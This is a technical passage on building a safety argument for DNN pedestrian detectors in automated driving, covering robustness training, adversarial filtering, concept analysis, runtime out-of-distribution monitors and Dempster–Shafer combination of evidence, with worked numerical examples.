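2. It blends the results with each other and then with the original, so that the scene stays recognisable.
3. It repeats this to obtain a second altered version.
4. It runs the network on the original and both altered versions, and penalises differences between the three outputs.

If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the three outputs and m is their average, the quantity that training minimises is

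L = L₀ + λ · [KL(p₀‖m) + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m)] / 3

L₀ is the ordinary error on the original image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from m, and the average of the three terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the network gives a pixel a 90 percent probability of belonging to a person in the original image, but 80 and 10 percent in the two altered versions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.29. If the probabilities are 90, 88 and 86 percent, it is about 0.001.

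The penalty depends only on whether the network's outputs agree, not on whether they are correct. If the network misses a person in all three versions of an image, the penalty is zero, and only L₀ trains the network to find that person. AugMix can therefore make detections more stable, but it does little for people the network misses even in clear images.

The project's published example compares how an ordinary segmentation network and one trained with AugMix process a street photograph with artificial rain. This illustrates the effect, but a safety argument needs miss rates over many images for each type of disturbance.

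Besides the general pattern for robustness, Nagel's report contains an assessment diagram from the brittleness workstream. According to Schwalbe, before engineers rely on any method's results, they have to establish that it measures what they need, that it is known to work, and that they are applying it correctly.

These conditions raise doubts about AugMix. Artificial rain may lack the reflections on a wet road, and then the test does not measure what the engineers need. Evidence that the method works for classifying small photographs may not carry over to detecting pedestrians. If the developers train with the same artificial rain that the testers use, a good result may only mean that the network has learned to handle that effect. The testers should therefore keep some types of disturbance out of the training.

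### Adversarial images and a filter against them

Random noise rarely exposes the network's greatest weakness. An adversarial image contains a small change calculated to make the network fail, usually by working out how each pixel affects the output. ISO 21448 excludes attacks on the car, but safety engineers can still use adversarial images to see how small a change can alter a detection.

Filtering the camera image is one possible defence. Schwalbe cites work by Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), with Hüger among the co-authors, who examined adversarial images in the Fourier domain and proposed a Wiener filter to protect semantic segmentation. The Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. If a disturbance is concentrated in certain patterns, a filter can weaken those and leave the others mostly intact. The textbook form of the Wiener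 filter multiplies each frequency f by

W(f) = S(f) / (S(f) + N(f))

where S is the strength of the undisturbed image at that frequency and N the strength of the disturbance. With S = 90 and N = 10, the filter keeps 90 percent of the pattern. With S = 2 and N = 8, it keeps only 20 percent.

The filter works without any change to the network and takes little computing time, but it also removes real detail at the frequencies it weakens. With the camera described above, the arm of a pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 4 pixels wide, so the detector may depend on fine detail. Testers therefore have to measure the miss rate on clean, filtered images too.

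An attacker who knows about the filter can also calculate a new disturbance for the filter and the network together. The filter is a simple mathematical operation, so this is hardly more difficult than attacking the network alone. If testers only replay disturbances calculated for the unprotected network, they will overestimate the protection. A good result is evidence that the filter protects against those disturbances, and perhaps similar ones, but not against the worst possible disturbance.

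### Looking for concepts inside the network

Tests with altered images reveal that a detector fails without revealing why. Inside the network, each layer turns the image into a grid with many numbers at every position, and nobody has assigned a meaning to these numbers. Concept analysis is a way of finding out whether they contain human concepts such as "eye" or "leg". Schwalbe started from an existing method, Net2Vec, and adapted it to large object detectors, high-resolution images and small parts of objects. The procedure has four steps:

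1. Analysts mark the concept in a small number of images.
2. They run the trained network on these images and record the numbers z at each position of one layer.
3. They train a simple model, c = σ(w·z + b), where σ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. A high value of c means that the concept is probably present at that position.
4. They compare the model's output with the marked areas on new images.

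The weights w give the direction in which the layer's numbers change when an eye is present. The extra model has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to recognise eyes by itself even if the detector did not use them.

Schwalbe used the method to check whether a network represents concepts relevant to its task, such as facial features for detecting pedestrians, and whether its representation is independent of properties that should not matter, such as body size. She also built simple substitute models that imitate a network's decisions using such concepts, so a person can inspect the logic.

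An early experiment shows how much the analysis depends on the analyst's choices. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, analysed a network that sorted small images of German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2 percent accuracy. They searched one of the network's layers for the digits on speed-limit signs. A single position in the layer covered too little of the image to tell a "3" from a "5", because their lower halves look the same, so they used a window of 3 × 4 positions.

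They then tried different ways of training the extra model for the digit "3" and measured its overlap with the true position. With one standard objective, the overlap was 0.47 when they first trained the model on a simpler task and 0.09 when they did not. With another, it was 0.42 with the simpler task and 0.03 without it. The traffic-sign network was the same each time. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks a concept, because the analysts may have failed to find it.

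A high score shows that a layer contains information about legs, but the later layers may not use that information. Schwalbe and Schels describe how to check this by calculating how much the network's decision changes when the layer's numbers move slightly in the direction w. A large change suggests that the concept influences the decision. This result holds only for small changes around the images that the analysts tested.

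Concepts also make it possible to check rules. Schwalbe's example is that a head implies a person. The detector does not output heads, so a concept model supplies them, and fuzzy logic handles the fact that both outputs are matters of degree. In one common version, the truth of "if A, then B" is

min(1, 1 − A + B)

If the concept model gives a value of 0.9 for a head and the detector gives 0.2 for a person at the same place, the rule has a truth value of 0.3, and the image is worth inspecting. Schwalbe reports that such checks uncovered a substantial share of errors. But if a hood hides the head, the values might be 0.1 and 0, and the rule would have a truth value of 0.9 even though the detector misses the person.

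In a safety argument, Schwalbe and Schels use such results to support the claim that the network works with the right concepts and relations. This evidence does not replace the miss rate, but it makes good test results more believable, because a network that recognises legs and heads is more likely to detect a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat than one that relies on the background.

### A detector built around body parts

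Feifel built concepts into the network instead of searching for them after training. His detector draws boxes and also assigns pixels to heads, torsos, arms and legs. The network learns a reference vector x for each of these concepts. It then classifies each position by the squared distance ‖z − x‖² between the feature vector z at that position and each reference vector. Training moves the feature vectors for legs closer to the reference vector for legs and moves those for the background farther from it. A simple rule then checks that each box contains at least one body part.

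He had first tried a version in which the network found its own reference vectors, called prototypes. This reduced misses among nearby pedestrians but increased them among those further away. When he looked at the pedestrians closest to each prototype, it was hard to tell what distinguished one prototype from another. The network had an orderly structure that people still could not interpret, so he switched to body parts.

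He compared the body-part detector with a similar one that also outputs body parts but has no reference vectors. He trained and tested both on SynPeDS, the project's synthetic dataset. The miss rates below are for nearby, clearly visible pedestrians. "Ghost detections" are boxes where there is nobody. The log-average miss rate combines the miss rates at several permitted numbers of ghost detections. The backbone is the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

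| | Without reference vectors | With reference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of body parts from background (1 is perfect, −1 the worst) | −0.19 | 0.91 |
| Log-average miss rate, MDLA backbone | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Log-average miss rate, HRNet backbone | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| Miss rate at 0.1 ghost detections per image | 2.26% | 2.06% |
| Miss rate at 1 false positive of any kind per image | 1.73% | 1.92% |

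The internal separation improved greatly, but the training was designed to do this. The effect on missed pedestrians is unclear. Of the 2,083 nearby, clearly visible pedestrians in the test images, the detector with reference vectors missed 43 instead of 47 at one setting and 40 instead of 36 at the other. A difference of four could easily be chance, since Valeo's four identical training runs also produced different scores. The results do support Feifel's more modest conclusion that making a detector easier to interpret need not make it worse.

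He also tested whether the distances for body parts and background differ, and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level for every body part. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test compares average distances, which can differ even if many individual pixels are on the wrong side. The test also treats pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels of the same leg are very similar. With so many pixels, even a tiny difference would be significant.

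To test robustness, Feifel altered the test images and measured how much the separation between body parts and background changed. The strictest version of his measure did not change with brightness or saturation, but fell by 0.02 with contrast and 0.11 with hue. Of these four alterations, the training had included only brightness, so the stable result for saturation is more informative. But the safety argument depends on how many more pedestrians the detector misses when the colours change, and this test measures only distances inside the network.

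His most useful result concerns how well a detector trained on synthetic images works on real ones, a question Valeo's experiments had left open. All the networks in the next table were tested on street photographs from Cityscapes, on which CityPersons is based.

| Training | Log-average miss rate | Body-part overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, without reference vectors | 11.74% | 48% |
| Synthetic images, with reference vectors | 9.98% | 60% |
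| Synthetic images, with reference vectors, plus unlabelled photographs | 3.09% | 67% |
| Labelled photographs, without reference vectors | 0.24% | 75% |

For the version with unlabelled photographs, a network labels the photographs itself. Training treats a pixel as part of a leg, for example, if the network's confidence is above 0.6, and as background if it is below 0.4. Pixels in between are ignored. This removes most of the gap, but the miss rate is still about 13 times as high as with labelled photographs. Synthetic images therefore could not replace real ones, at least for this detector.

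All these miss rates may be somewhat too low. Feifel evaluated each network on the validation images after every pass through the training data, used the scores to choose which saved version to keep, and reported results on the same images. Labels on real photographs therefore also helped to select a detector that had supposedly learned without them. A separate set of test images would have avoided both problems.

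He defended the dissertation in December 2025 but had published its main methods between 2021 and 2023, so its scores describe detectors of that time. On the usual CityPersons benchmark, his basic detector had a log-average miss rate of 8.8 percent, against 8.7 percent for the best method he lists. For heavily hidden pedestrians, the figures were 41.6 and 32.6 percent, a large difference that does not show in the headline score and that matters at junctions with parked cars.

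### Heatmaps

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that influenced a detection. White-box methods calculate it by tracing the output back through the network's internal values towards the pixels. Black-box methods cover one patch of the image after another and record how much the output changes. For example, if the network no longer detects a pedestrian when the legs are covered, the legs influenced the detection.

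Covering patches is easy to understand but slow. An image divided into 40 × 25 patches takes 1,000 extra runs of the network for one heatmap, too many for a car that processes 20 images per second. The project partner umlaut therefore worked on making heatmap methods faster. It wanted to use them to detect anomalies while the car is driving and to derive a measure for checking networks beforehand.

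Heatmaps are good at exposing a detector's reliance on irrelevant parts of an image. If it responds mainly to the kerb, for example, developers have reason to change the training images. A sensible-looking map is much weaker evidence that the detector uses the right features, because it covers one decision on one image and shows where the network found something useful but not what it found. If a pedestrian's legs are bright on the map, the network may recognise legs, or it may respond to any dark vertical shape. Feifel likewise considers such maps too limited to explain a whole network.

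### How a scatterplot led to the cyclists

Unlike a heatmap, visual analytics shows thousands of results at once. The project's engineers used a tool that combines the detector's results with the metadata of each image. One table contains properties of the image, such as its brightness and the number of pedestrians, along with the size, position and detection score of each pedestrian. Users can filter this table, plot any two properties against each other and draw a box around interesting points to see the images behind them.

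In their example, the engineers examined a segmentation network on synthetic images from BIT Technology Solutions. They plotted each pedestrian's size in pixels against the IoU, the overlap between the network's output and the true area. As expected, larger pedestrians generally scored higher, but a group of large figures had low scores. When the engineers looked at those images, they found that some of the figures were riding bicycles.

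The engineers only needed to have recorded the size of each figure and did not have to suspect cyclists beforehand. This is an advantage over tests that start from a list of disturbances. An average over all pedestrians would have hidden the group, since small, distant figures score low anyway.

The plot suggests a hypothesis, which has several possible explanations. The training images may have contained too few cyclists. The network may have found the whole person but counted the bicycle as part of them. If a rider covers 3,000 pixels and the network marks all of these plus 3,000 pixels of bicycle, the IoU is only 0.5, although the car would brake correctly. Or the labels may be inconsistent about whether someone on a bicycle is a pedestrian, which would be a gap in the specification. The same question came up with the child on a scooter.

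To decide between these explanations, testers would have to compare cyclists and people on foot of the same size, in similar light and at similar distances, and count complete misses separately from inaccurate outlines. They would also need new images, because 20 properties give 190 pairs to plot, and about 10 of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. If the weakness is real, the developers can add images of cyclists, but they would have to measure the miss rate again to show whether the added images helped.

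### Using knowledge about traffic and physics

The methods described so far examine what a network has learned from images. The sister project KI Wissen tried to add knowledge that people already have. Its survey, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022), gives the scarcity of data on critical situations as the reason. Such data are expensive to collect and sometimes unethical to produce. The survey covers methods for building knowledge into a network, extracting what it has learned, and checking whether its outputs conform to known rules.

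Simple geometry shows how this can work. If the road is flat and the camera is 1.5 metres above it, a box that is h pixels high and ends b pixels below the horizon belongs to an object about 1.5 × h/b metres tall. A box with h = 120 and b = 100 fits an adult of 1.8 metres. A box with h = 200 and b = 50 would mean a person 6 metres tall, so it is probably a false detection.

Developers can use this rule in training by adding a penalty for implausible boxes:

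L = L₀ + λ · R

R measures how badly the output violates the rule, and λ is the weight given to R. The rule can also be used to check the network's outputs afterwards, without changing the network.

Checking detections against the rule is easier to explain in a safety argument because the rule is explicit, but it can be dangerous if the check deletes detections that fail. Suppose an adult stands 30 metres away behind a car bonnet that hides everything below 1.2 metres. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the visible part is 40 pixels high and ends 20 pixels below the horizon. Treating the bottom of the visible part as the person's feet gives a height of 3 metres, so a strict limit of 2.5 metres would remove a correct detection of someone who may be about to step into the road. Using the rule as a training penalty is less strict because images of partly hidden people can outweigh it, but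 then nobody can guarantee that the network will follow it.

Teaching a network traffic rules requires even more care, because a network that has learned that people cross at crossings may be slower to recognise someone who crosses elsewhere, and that person is in greater danger.

Wörmann and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues for detecting partly hidden pedestrians. It avoids this problem because it uses knowledge about bodies instead of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many of a detector's internal channels respond to particular parts of the body. They added a component that gives more weight to the channels for the visible parts, and in some versions they guided it with extra information, such as boxes around the visible area. The method outperformed the standard Faster R-CNN detector on three sets of street images. This result is evidence for a measure at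 design time, but it comes from outside KI Wissen.

More varied data may achieve as much as added knowledge. Wörmann and colleagues also report a study by Hasan and colleagues, who tested detectors on datasets other than those used for training. Given large and diverse training data, a carefully trained general-purpose detector outperformed methods designed specifically for pedestrians. The best results came from training first on the largest general collection and then on images closer to the intended use. Showing that built-in knowledge makes a detector safer therefore requires a comparison with an ordinary detector trained on equally good data.

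## Evidence from monitoring during driving

Better training and more varied images reduce a detector's errors, but some remain when the car goes on sale, and developers cannot foresee every situation it will encounter. The safety argument therefore relies partly on operation-time controls, which act while the car is driving. A monitor flags detector output that may be unreliable, and a fallback determines what the car does next.

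A car with a driver on board can hand over control. For a car without one, Sämann and Gross suggest in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) switching to a redundant system with different training data or sensors, or ending the automated drive as soon as possible. But in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues point out that a car at high speed on a motorway may not be able to reach a safe state immediately.

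Nagel describes a fallback that Valeo designed for a blocked lidar. The 3D boxes around pedestrians normally come from the lidar data. If frost, snow or spray blocks part of the lidar's view, the system fills that part with detections from a camera-only network. The concept assumes that the camera is clear, although the same snow could cover both sensors.

### Uncertainty from repeated passes

The network's own confidence score is the cheapest warning signal, but modern networks tend to be overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout is a way of getting a second signal from the same network. Dropout itself is a training technique in which the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, the small calculations that make up each layer, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

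1. The network processes the camera image with a random selection of units switched off.
2. It processes the same image several more times, each time with a different selection.
3. The software calculates the mean of the outputs, which serves as the detection score, and their spread, which measures how far the passes disagree.

Each selection of units amounts to a slightly different network. All of these networks were trained on the same images, so their outputs tend to be similar for images like those and may differ for unfamiliar ones.

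The spread helps to separate two causes of uncertainty. One is noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), as when a distant figure in fog covers only a few blurred pixels. The other is ignorance in the model (epistemic uncertainty), as when someone wears a costume that never appeared in the training images. More training images can reduce the ignorance but not the noise. If pₜ is the probability of a pedestrian in pass t, and p̄ is the mean over all passes, then

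p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term estimates the noise and the second the ignorance. Ten passes could give these results:

| | Outputs of the ten passes | Mean | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant figure in fog | 0.5 in all ten | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Person in a costume | 0.95 in five, 0.05 in five | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

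The mean is the same in both rows, so a single score of 0.5 could not distinguish these cases. But if all ten passes miss the person in the costume, the mean and the spread are both close to zero, as they are on an empty road. The project's engineers therefore wanted rigorous tests of the assumption that uncertainty rises outside the training data.

Repeated passes also take time. At 20 images per second, the car has 50 milliseconds for each image, but if one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten take 200. Developers can save time by limiting dropout to the last few layers, so that the software calculates the earlier ones just once. The project's engineers considered the extra time acceptable compared with that of alternatives such as deep ensembles, which consist of several separately trained networks. Carmakers may be stricter, since Nagel notes that doubling the run time, as an ensemble of two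 networks does, often rules a method out for products.

Valeo compared Monte Carlo dropout with the network's ordinary confidence values after calibration, and usually found little difference. Calibration adjusts the values so that, for example, outputs with 90 percent confidence are correct 90 percent of the time. Valeo divided the network's raw scores by a constant, which reduced the calibration error from 1.9 to 1.1. It preferred this method because it takes almost no extra computing time. Before relying on the calibrated values in a car, engineers would need to repeat the comparison on unfamiliar images, where estimating the network's uncertainty matters most.

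Valeo then used the calibrated values to improve the output. Its software estimated how each pixel had moved since the previous images, aligned the earlier outputs with the current one, and combined them pixel by pixel according to their confidence. According to Nagel, this made the segmentation much more robust against sudden disturbances. It should help more with a splash of water on the lens than with dirt that stays there.

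### Noticing that the car has left its ODD

The detector's safety contract holds only under its assumptions, so the car has to notice when it leaves its ODD. The project's engineers proposed three methods that complement each other:

- The car can compare its position with a map. This works well if the ODD consists of certain junctions, but the map contains no weather and may not show recent roadworks.
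- Some sensors measure a condition directly. A rain sensor can report that the rain is heavier than the ODD allows, but engineers have to think of each such condition and install a sensor for it.
- Out-of-distribution detection compares the camera image with the training data and reports strong differences. It needs no list of conditions.

An image can differ from the training data even though the car is inside its ODD. If the ODD includes snow but the training images do not, an out-of-distribution warning is justified because the detector has never learned to handle snow. Conversely, a junction outside the permitted area may look just like those in the training images, and then the car can detect the problem only from the map. Nagel equates the ODD with the distribution of the training data, which hides the difference between the two.

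### Valeo's out-of-distribution experiment

Valeo built its monitor into DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network. The network's encoder compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, and its decoder turns these numbers into a class for every pixel. After training the network, Valeo froze it so that the segmentation would not change, then added a second decoder that learned to reconstruct the original image from the same numbers. This decoder should learn to reconstruct only images like those in the training data, so a poor reconstruction should indicate an unfamiliar image.

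The measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the image and its reconstruction, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percent of the brightness range, and a PSNR of 14 to about 20 percent.

The project's own images had too little variety in weather and light for this experiment, so Valeo used the SYNTHIA dataset. Valeo trained the network and the second decoder on 2,392 dawn images from two simulated routes. It then tested them on two other routes, with 1,775 dawn images and 13,921 images in ten other conditions, including night, fog, rain and summer.

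| Images averaged | Time at 5 images per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 seconds | dawn mostly 18 to 22 dB, other conditions mostly 13 to 20 dB, clear overlap |
| 10 | 2 seconds | some overlap between 18 and 19 dB |
| 50 | 10 seconds | complete separation |

Sämann and Gross describe the last result as 100 percent correct detection. However, detection takes ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. That is fast enough to notice nightfall, but much too slow when the car turns a corner into low sun. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the delay. It may help less than they hope, because 50 images taken within 2.5 seconds are nearly identical, so averaging their values removes little of the variation.

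The 1,775 dawn images also provide few tests, since in groups of 50 they give only 35 averages. Even if these were independent, 35 results without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8 percent, or about one false alarm every two minutes.

The warnings would have been useful, since segmentation was much worse in the unfamiliar conditions. Within each group, however, the PSNR of a single image did not predict its segmentation quality. Among the unfamiliar images, those with better reconstructions tended to have slightly worse segmentations. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (2020) reports a strong correlation between PSNR and loss of segmentation performance, but it uses mean scores. The results can both be true if PSNR distinguishes night images from dawn images but does not show which dawn images will be segmented well.

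A monitor of this kind is also unlikely to detect a single unusual pedestrian. A person who covers 40 × 120 pixels takes up about 0.5 percent of an image the size Valeo used. If the squared error is 0.01 elsewhere and ten times as high on the person, the PSNR falls only from 20 to 19.8 decibels, a much smaller difference than the variation of about 4 decibels among the dawn images alone.

A similar monitor from Bosch, a variational autoencoder (VAE), did worse. The VAE is a separate network that compresses an image into a probability distribution and reconstructs the image from it. The partners had used it as evidence in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram in the first half of 2020, before anyone had implemented it for the project. When Valeo tested it later that year, with dawn as the familiar condition, the reconstruction error did not distinguish dawn images from images taken in conditions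 such as rain or a winter night. Several measures of the distance between the compressed images also failed to do so. Valeo inspected about 50 images as well and found no connection between reconstruction errors and segmentation errors. It concluded that it could not confirm the VAE's effectiveness for its intended use.

It was right to check the VAE before relying on it, and the diagram alone would not have revealed the problem. But the two tests do not prove that the second decoder is the better monitor. Nagel mentions no averaging over sequences for the VAE, and without averaging, the second decoder also failed to separate the conditions cleanly.

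### Remaining misses and needless interventions

The project's engineers required proof of good separation and sufficient data for an out-of-distribution monitor, and both requirements make sense for any monitor. Valeo's experiment partly meets the first, but its data are too limited for the second, because SYNTHIA's conditions are distinct, whereas real fog thickens gradually.

For the safety argument, the most important figure is the share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches. Let N be the number of encounters with relevant pedestrians, m the detector's miss rate, c the monitor's catch rate for these misses, and f its false-alarm rate when the detector is right. Then

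remaining misses = N · m · (1 − c)

needless interventions = N · (1 − m) · f

Suppose a detector encounters 10,000 pedestrians and misses 2 percent of them, or 200. If the monitor catches 80 percent of these misses, 40 remain. If the fallback works every time, the car fails to react to 0.4 percent of pedestrians instead of 2 percent. If the monitor also raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the 9,800 pedestrians the detector found, the car intervenes needlessly 98 times.

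The monitor also runs when there are no pedestrians. If it produces a result every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means three or four needless interventions an hour. If the fallback is hard braking, each could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers therefore cannot simply make the monitor more sensitive until it catches everything.

The 80 percent catch rate also has to hold for the pedestrians whom the detector actually misses. Suppose most of them are partly hidden people at dusk, and the monitor has trouble with the same images:

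| | Encounters | Missed by the detector | Monitor's catch rate | Remaining misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 9,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Dusk, partly hidden | 1,000 | 180 | 10% | 162 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 18% | 164 |

Engineers who had tested the monitor only in good light would expect 20 misses to remain, but there would be 164. The monitor would have removed less than a fifth of the original misses.

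Monitors that share the detector's camera, training images or encoder are especially likely to have this problem. Monte Carlo dropout and Valeo's second decoder share all three. Aslam and colleagues use a second sensor instead. Their monitor compares the objects that one network finds in the camera image with those that another finds in the lidar data. It reports a problem if the two sets differ too much within an area around the car, whose size and shape depend on factors such as speed and steering angle.

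This monitor, like Valeo's search for corner cases, cannot detect a person whom both networks miss. Even very different observers can fail for the same reason. Aslam and colleagues cite the 2016 Tesla accident, in which neither the driver nor Autopilot recognised the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. They tested their monitor qualitatively, on a model car in a laboratory, so its catch rate on real roads is still unknown.

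### Monitors in recent research

AutoDevSafeOps, a three-year German project that began in October 2022, dealt with safety across repeated software updates. In their final report, Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025, in *MANNHEIM*) give an example of why updates and monitoring should be combined. A traffic-sign detector trained on simulated images lost almost 40 percent of its performance when the simulated conditions changed. Retraining with suitably altered images raised its accuracy to over 90 percent.

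The project's monitor, AURORA, combines the two techniques that Valeo had examined. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the image, and a classifier works from the compressed version. AURORA applies Monte Carlo dropout only to the classifier. This design saves time because the car needs no separate monitoring network and repeats only the classifier's calculations.

On handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, AURORA reached an AUROC of 91 percent. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 91 percent does not mean that the monitor catches 91 percent of unfamiliar images, since the catch rate depends on how many false alarms the engineers accept. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, the trade-off would look like this for the 10,000 encounters and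 200 misses above:

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Remaining misses | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 134 | 98 |
| 5% | 60% | 80 | 490 |
| 10% | 73% | 54 | 980 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that every missed pedestrian appears in an unfamiliar image and every detected pedestrian in a familiar one. Digits and traffic signs are also much simpler than street scenes with pedestrians.

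AutoDevSafeOps also planned what should happen after a warning. In its ARTEMIS process, the car discards the network's output for an unfamiliar image and stores the image in a cloud database with the time, position and sensor state. Experts label the stored images, and the developers retrain the network, check its safety again and release it in stages. When the car discards a pedestrian detector's output, it must treat the area ahead as unknown, not empty.

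Valeo had outlined a related process in 2020, using high uncertainty to select images for the test data. Neither process collects the most dangerous cases, in which the network confidently misses a person and the monitor does not flag the error. Engineers need another source for these images, such as disagreements between camera and lidar.

Other researchers focus on single objects instead of whole images. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) deals with objects outside the classes a 3D detector was trained on, and starts from the question of what information the car needs about them. For braking, an unknown object's position and size may matter more than its class.

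*TRIM* (2026) describes missed objects as silent failures, because the car's path planner receives no sign that anything is missing. Its monitor tracks statistics of a lidar detector's internal activity over time, and the detector needs no retraining. On nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic recordings, the monitor recognised failures better than an otherwise matching one that used single frames. This fits Valeo's finding that sequences separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions better than single images. But a monitor that needs several frames warns later, so engineers have to measure how many failures it catches while the car can still brake.

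## Combining the evidence into a judgement of safety

By the end of the project, the partners had miss rates, dataset analyses, robustness tests and results from monitors. The safety argument's top claim was that the system detects relevant pedestrians in time for the car to brake. Good results do not automatically make that claim true, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough to support it.

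The partners assumed from the start that a DNN needs additional measures around it, and they did not aim to prove a particular detector safe. Gimm and Schicktanz credit the project with showing, with evidence, that defined quality criteria were met. This is compatible with the partners' position, because a detector can meet every defined criterion and still not be safe enough for the road.

### Belief, disbelief and unassigned mass

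In the first half of 2021, Valeo and other partners examined two ways to calculate how strongly the evidence supports a safety goal: Bayesian belief networks, which give each claim a single probability, and Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives it an interval. Nagel considers Dempster–Shafer theory well suited to DNNs because the length of the interval shows how uncertain the evidence is.

For a claim such as "the network is robust against motion blur", an assessor divides a total of 1 into three parts:

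- belief (b), the share of the evidence that supports the claim;
- disbelief (d), the share that speaks against it;
- unassigned mass (u), the share that leaves the question open.

The interval runs from b to b + u. *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2026) uses a coin to explain how this differs from ordinary probability. For a coin known to be fair, heads and tails each receive 0.5. If nobody knows whether the coin is fair, the whole mass can stay unassigned. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish the two cases.

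Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. With K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂ as the conflict between them,

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

and the rest is disbelief. Suppose test report A supports the claim with a belief of 0.8 and report B with 0.7, and both leave the rest unassigned. There is no conflict, so K is zero, and the products are:

| | B supports the claim (0.7) | B leaves it open (0.3) |
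|---|---|---|
| A supports the claim (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| A leaves it open (0.2) | 0.14 | 0.06 |

At least one report supports the claim in three of the four cells, which add up to 0.94. Only 0.06 remains unassigned.

Valeo tried the method on a simplified argument about robustness against two types of disturbance, each tested on two datasets. Experts judged the sub-goals, and Valeo converted their judgements into masses, which it combined into masses for the top goal. It then converted these into a verdict to accept or reject the goal, with a level of certainty.

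At the lower level of such an argument, two datasets can support the same claim about blur, so together they increase the belief in that claim, as in the table. But the top goal requires the network to be robust against both blur and noise, so the belief in it is the product of the beliefs in the two claims. With 0.94 for blur and 0.80 for noise, the belief in the top goal is only 0.75. If a larger argument needed 20 independent claims, each with a belief of 0.94, the belief that all of them hold would be 0.29.

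The experts' judgements are the weakest part of the method. Finding 98 percent of pedestrians in a test does not justify a belief of 0.98 that the detector is safe, or even that its true miss rate is below 3 percent. The justified belief depends on how many images were tested and how they were chosen, and two experts could reasonably give very different values. Their disagreement then carries through the calculation to the top goal.

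### When two reports share their images

The value of 0.94 is correct only if the reasons for doubting report A are independent of the reasons for doubting report B. Suppose both reports rest on the same test set, and there is a 15 percent chance that its images differ too much from real streets to support any conclusion, which would make both reports worthless. If the remaining doubts are independent, the combined belief is about 0.84, and the unassigned mass is 0.16 instead of 0.06. If the test set is the only reason for doubting either report, and anything that invalidates A also invalidates B, the combined belief is 0.8, the same as for report A alone.

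The error grows with repetition. Dempster's rule combines five reports with a belief of 0.7 each into a belief of 0.998, even if all five are analyses of the same images. This could realistically happen with brittleness tests, which typically produce many altered copies of one set of photographs. Two synthetic datasets can also share digital figures and a renderer, along with the renderer's flaws.

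The same problem affects safety measures. In the project's last six months, Valeo drew a diagram for two training methods, Volkswagen's AugMix and adversarial training from the FZI research centre. The diagram contains a separate argument for each method that it increases overall robustness and has negligible side effects. But if, for example, each method alone prevents 50 of 200 misses, they may prevent the same 50, so someone has to train a network with both and count the misses again.

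Dempster's rule can also obscure evidence against a claim. Suppose report A supports the claim with 0.8, and report B counts against it with 0.7. The conflict K is 0.56, and dividing by 1 − K gives a belief of 0.55, a disbelief of 0.32 and an unassigned mass of 0.14. The result favours acceptance even though one test gave strong evidence of a weakness. Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to the unassigned mass, which is then 0.62. This is more useful to a safety engineer, who should find out why the tests disagree before accepting the claim.

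### Two claims missing from a small argument

Even with independent sources, a calculated belief means little unless the lower claims imply the upper one. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, checked this for a small example of pedestrian detection. They called a detection safe if the predicted box fully contains the labelled box, since the car might otherwise treat the uncovered part of the person as free space. They added a step after the network that enlarges every box by the largest factors needed to make the predicted boxes in the training images cover their labels. In the example, these factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

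Their first argument had one goal and two supporting claims:

- G1: everywhere in the ODD, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians.
- E1: the training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
- E2: in the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

Most reviewers would probably accept this. Cheng and colleagues translated the three statements into logical formulas and tried to derive G1 from E1 and E2 using PVS, software for constructing and checking proofs. The derivation worked only after they had added two claims:

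- E3: in the training data, the labelled boxes contain the actual pedestrians.
- E4: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E4 is simple geometry, but E3 can be false. Some of the 3D boxes used as labels in KI Absicherung's data were misaligned, so an enlarged box that covered one of these labels might still have left part of the pedestrian outside.

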